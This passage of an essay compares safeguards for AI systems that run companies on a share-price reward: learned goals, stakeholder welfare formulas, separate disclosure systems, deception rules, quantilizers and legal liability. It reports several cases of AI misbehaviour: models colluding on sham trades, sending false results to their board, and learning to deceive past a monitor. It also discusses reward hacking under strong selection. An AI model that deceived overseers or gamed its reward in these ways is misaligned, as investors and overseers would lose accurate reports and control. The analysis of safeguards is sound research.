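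But the machine also learns managers' mistakes. Nikolov and colleagues found that it learned to underestimate the shadow cost of capital, which is the true cost to the company of tying up another dollar. Suppose that cost is 10% a year, but the machine uses 8%. It would value a project that costs 100 and earns 9 a year forever at 9 / 0.08 = 112.5 and approve it, although the project is worth only 9 / 0.10 = 90. The bias remained after the researchers allowed for obstacles to borrowing, intangible assets, psychological factors, and environmental and social goals. A summary of a talk by Schürhoff describes the result as too much investment and too little exploration.

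This seems to contradict Stein's model, which predicts that managers turn down good investments. Both could be true if managers overspend on projects that investors can see, such as factories, and underspend on things they can't, such as client service.

Nikolov and colleagues suggest using their method to correct managers' biases as well as detect them. Somebody would first have to decide what counts as a bias. A manager who invests at 8% may have misjudged the cost of capital, wanted a bigger company, or tried to save jobs. Calling the investment an error assumes that the owner already has a standard for what the manager should have wanted, but the machine was supposed to provide that standard.

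### Adding other people's interests to the goal

An owner who does know what the company should value can write it down. Foster and Rawski, in *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, combine the welfare of shareholders, employees, customers and society into one number:

$$U = \left(\sum_i \theta_i W_i^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $W_i$ is the welfare of group $i$, $\theta_i$ is its weight, and $\rho$ sets how easily one group's gain can make up for another's loss. In an example with only shareholders and employees, each weighted 0.5, one plan gives shareholders 100 and employees nothing, and another gives both groups 45. With $\rho = 1$, the formula is a weighted average, so the first plan scores 50 and the second 45. With $\rho = 0.5$, the first plan scores only 25 and the second still scores 45. The manager still maximises a single number, as Jensen required.

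In Foster and Rawski's simulated company, an AI manager sets output, wages and spending on benefits to society. Training the model on the formula made its decisions more consistent and closer to the company's stated priorities than describing the company and its objectives in a prompt did. This is encouraging, but the simulation provides a value for each group's welfare, which a real company would have to measure. Shapira and Zingales estimated the harm to DuPont's neighbours only decades later, and a manager that maximises the formula would have a reason to keep any such estimate low.

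### Taking disclosure and share dealing away from the manager

An owner could have one system run the business and assign earnings calls, forecasts, buybacks and share sales to a separate system, or to people. The owner would reward them for something other than a high share price.

One option is to reward the system for an accurate share price. In the earlier example of the departing customer, the price after the earnings call was 100 if the system told the truth, 110 if it stayed silent, 112 if it gave the misleading renewal rate and 115 if it lied. If the system loses points equal to the square of the gap between that price and the later price of 100, the penalties are 0, 100, 144 and 225, so telling the truth scores best. Ordinary luck adds the same amount to all four penalties on average, so it slows learning but doesn't change the ranking. The penalty also applies when the first price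 is too low, so the system gains nothing by issuing gloomy forecasts.

The disclosure system would need direct access to contracts and emails, because otherwise the manager could leave out the customer's notice. It should probably also be a different model from the manager, since in *CoffeeBench* two copies of GPT-6 Astra readily cooperated on sham trades that Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused.

Those trades were sales of coffee between companies, so the manager would still have controlled them. The manager could also still cut maintenance to raise this year's earnings, and the disclosure system would then report the higher earnings accurately. There is also a conflict with decision markets, since Hanson wants people with inside information to trade in them. An owner who wanted both could publish the relevant records, but competitors would see them too.

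### Rules against deception

The simplest limit is to forbid dishonesty in the prompt. One added sentence stopped the sham trades in *CoffeeBench*, but a similar instruction did little to stop models from sending false results to their board in *Survive at All Costs*. A software check that blocks any sale far from the market price doesn't depend on the model following instructions, but someone has to anticipate each trick. If training penalises deception, the system may learn to deceive in ways the monitor misses, as the model in MONA's loan experiment did.

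A rule against false statements would still allow the misleading renewal rate. A broader rule could forbid any disclosure that makes investors' beliefs about an important subject less accurate. Auditors might test a draft by asking several language models how likely the company is to lose a large customer, both before and after the models read it. If the draft made their answers less accurate, the company would have to rewrite it. Nobody seems to have tried this test on an AI manager, and it would work only for subjects the auditors thought to ask about.

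### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

If the highest-scoring plan is often a trick, an owner could tell the manager to choose a plan that scores well but not necessarily highest. Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formalised this idea as a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the plans human managers might propose, weighted by how likely a human is to choose each one. It ranks the plans by expected score and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%.

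Suppose the base distribution contains 10,000 equally likely plans. One is a disguised fraud that would raise the share price more than any other plan but cost the company 1,000. The rest are honest, with gains spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the system ranks them correctly.

| How the manager chooses | Expected gain from honest plans | Expected cost of fraud | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all plans | 5.00 | 0.10 | 4.90 |
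| At random from the top 10% | 9.49 | 1.00 | 8.49 |
| At random from the top 1% | 9.85 | 10.00 | −0.15 |
| The highest-scoring plan | 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 |

Choosing from the top 10% can make a harmful plan at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high. The limit for the top 1% is a hundred times. Taylor proved that these limits hold whatever the harm is, so the owner doesn't have to know what to look for. In the example, choosing from roughly the top 14% gives the best result, but finding that figure requires knowing how common and how costly the frauds are.

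*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same pattern in methods that select among a language model's answers. As selection on an imperfect score gets stronger, true quality may rise at first and then fall past a threshold. It may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then recover. To weaken the selection, an AI manager that tests 1,000 drafts of an earnings call could choose at random from the best 100 instead of taking the top scorer.

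*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. When the objective is share price, many of the available plans may be harmful. If the base distribution comes from people like the finance executives in Graham and colleagues' survey, cutting research to meet an earnings target is an ordinary plan, and choosing from the top 10% by share price would favour it.

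The method is also weaker when it is used repeatedly, as MIRI notes. If a scheme has four steps, and a human manager would take each one 10% of the time, a human would complete it about once in 10,000 attempts. A system that chooses from the top 10% at every step might complete it every time, if each step scores well. The owner could instead have the system rank whole multi-year strategies, but would then need a realistic distribution of them. An owner whose rivals always choose the highest-scoring plan may also not want to settle for one from the top 10%.

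### Legal limits on goals

An owner has little reason to adopt a safeguard that protects only outsiders. Armour and Eidenmueller therefore proposed that the law restrict what a company without human directors may pursue. Its founders would have to declare that its goal lies within a permitted "corridor", and the company would be forced to close if it strayed outside. A legislature could use this to prohibit the case they describe, a nuclear plant run for a short-term rise in the share price. Armour and Eidenmueller opposed letting officials approve or reject companies case by case, because the uncertainty would deter useful investment.

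A registrar can read a reward formula but can't tell from it what a system learned. An AI manager with a legal goal can also cause harm. For such cases Armour and Eidenmueller favour strict liability, under which the company pays for damage from its system's unlawful acts even if nobody was careless. Because the company may not have enough money to pay, they would also require it to buy insurance.

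The company in the earlier example skipped a safety system because it could never pay for the accident. Full insurance would change that decision. Covering a 5% chance of 1,000 of harm would cost about 50, so the company would spend 10 on safety to avoid that premium. If the law required cover of only 50, the premium would be 2.5 and the expected loss of the company's own assets about 5. The total of 7.5 is less than the 10 for the safety system, so the company would again skip it.

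Insurers can charge only for risks they know about, and in 1984 they would have struggled to price the harm from PFOA without seeing DuPont's files. Armour and Eidenmueller's main alternative is to make shareholders pay unmet damages in proportion to their holdings, so someone with 1% of the shares would owe 1%. They worry that rich owners could hide behind chains of foreign companies.

Armour and Eidenmueller also warn that countries keen to attract AI companies may compete to offer the weakest rules. The Cayman Islands already don't require company directors to be human. Some countries apply the law of the place where a company's managers work, but an AI manager can work wherever the company is registered. They call it naive to expect countries to cooperate voluntarily, and see more hope in blocs such as the European Union, which can bind their members. A country could still require insurance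 from any company that operates on its territory, wherever it is registered.

### How the proposals compare

The table shows whether each proposal addresses the main failures of a share-price reward. Only the three entries with an asterisk are based on direct evidence: the field experiment on 817 prediction markets, Foster and Rawski's simulation, and the mixed results of instructions to AI agents. The rest are based on argument. Nikolov and colleagues' evidence that a machine copies managers' errors is about the cost of capital, which has no column of its own.

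| Proposal | Mispricing | Noise | Earnings manipulation | Misleading disclosure | Short horizon | Omitted costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash paid over many years | Helps | Partly | Partly | Helps | Partly | No |
| Recovering rewards | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Decision markets | Worse if thinly traded* | Helps | No | No | No | No |
| Goal learned from past decisions | Helps | Helps | No | Partly | No | Partly |
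| Other groups' welfare in the goal | No | No | No | No | No | Partly* |
| Separate disclosure and share dealing | Partly | No | Partly | Helps | No | No |
| Rules against deception | No | No | Partly* | Partly | No | No |
| Choosing from the top 10% | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Legal limits and insurance | No | No | No | No | Partly | Helps |
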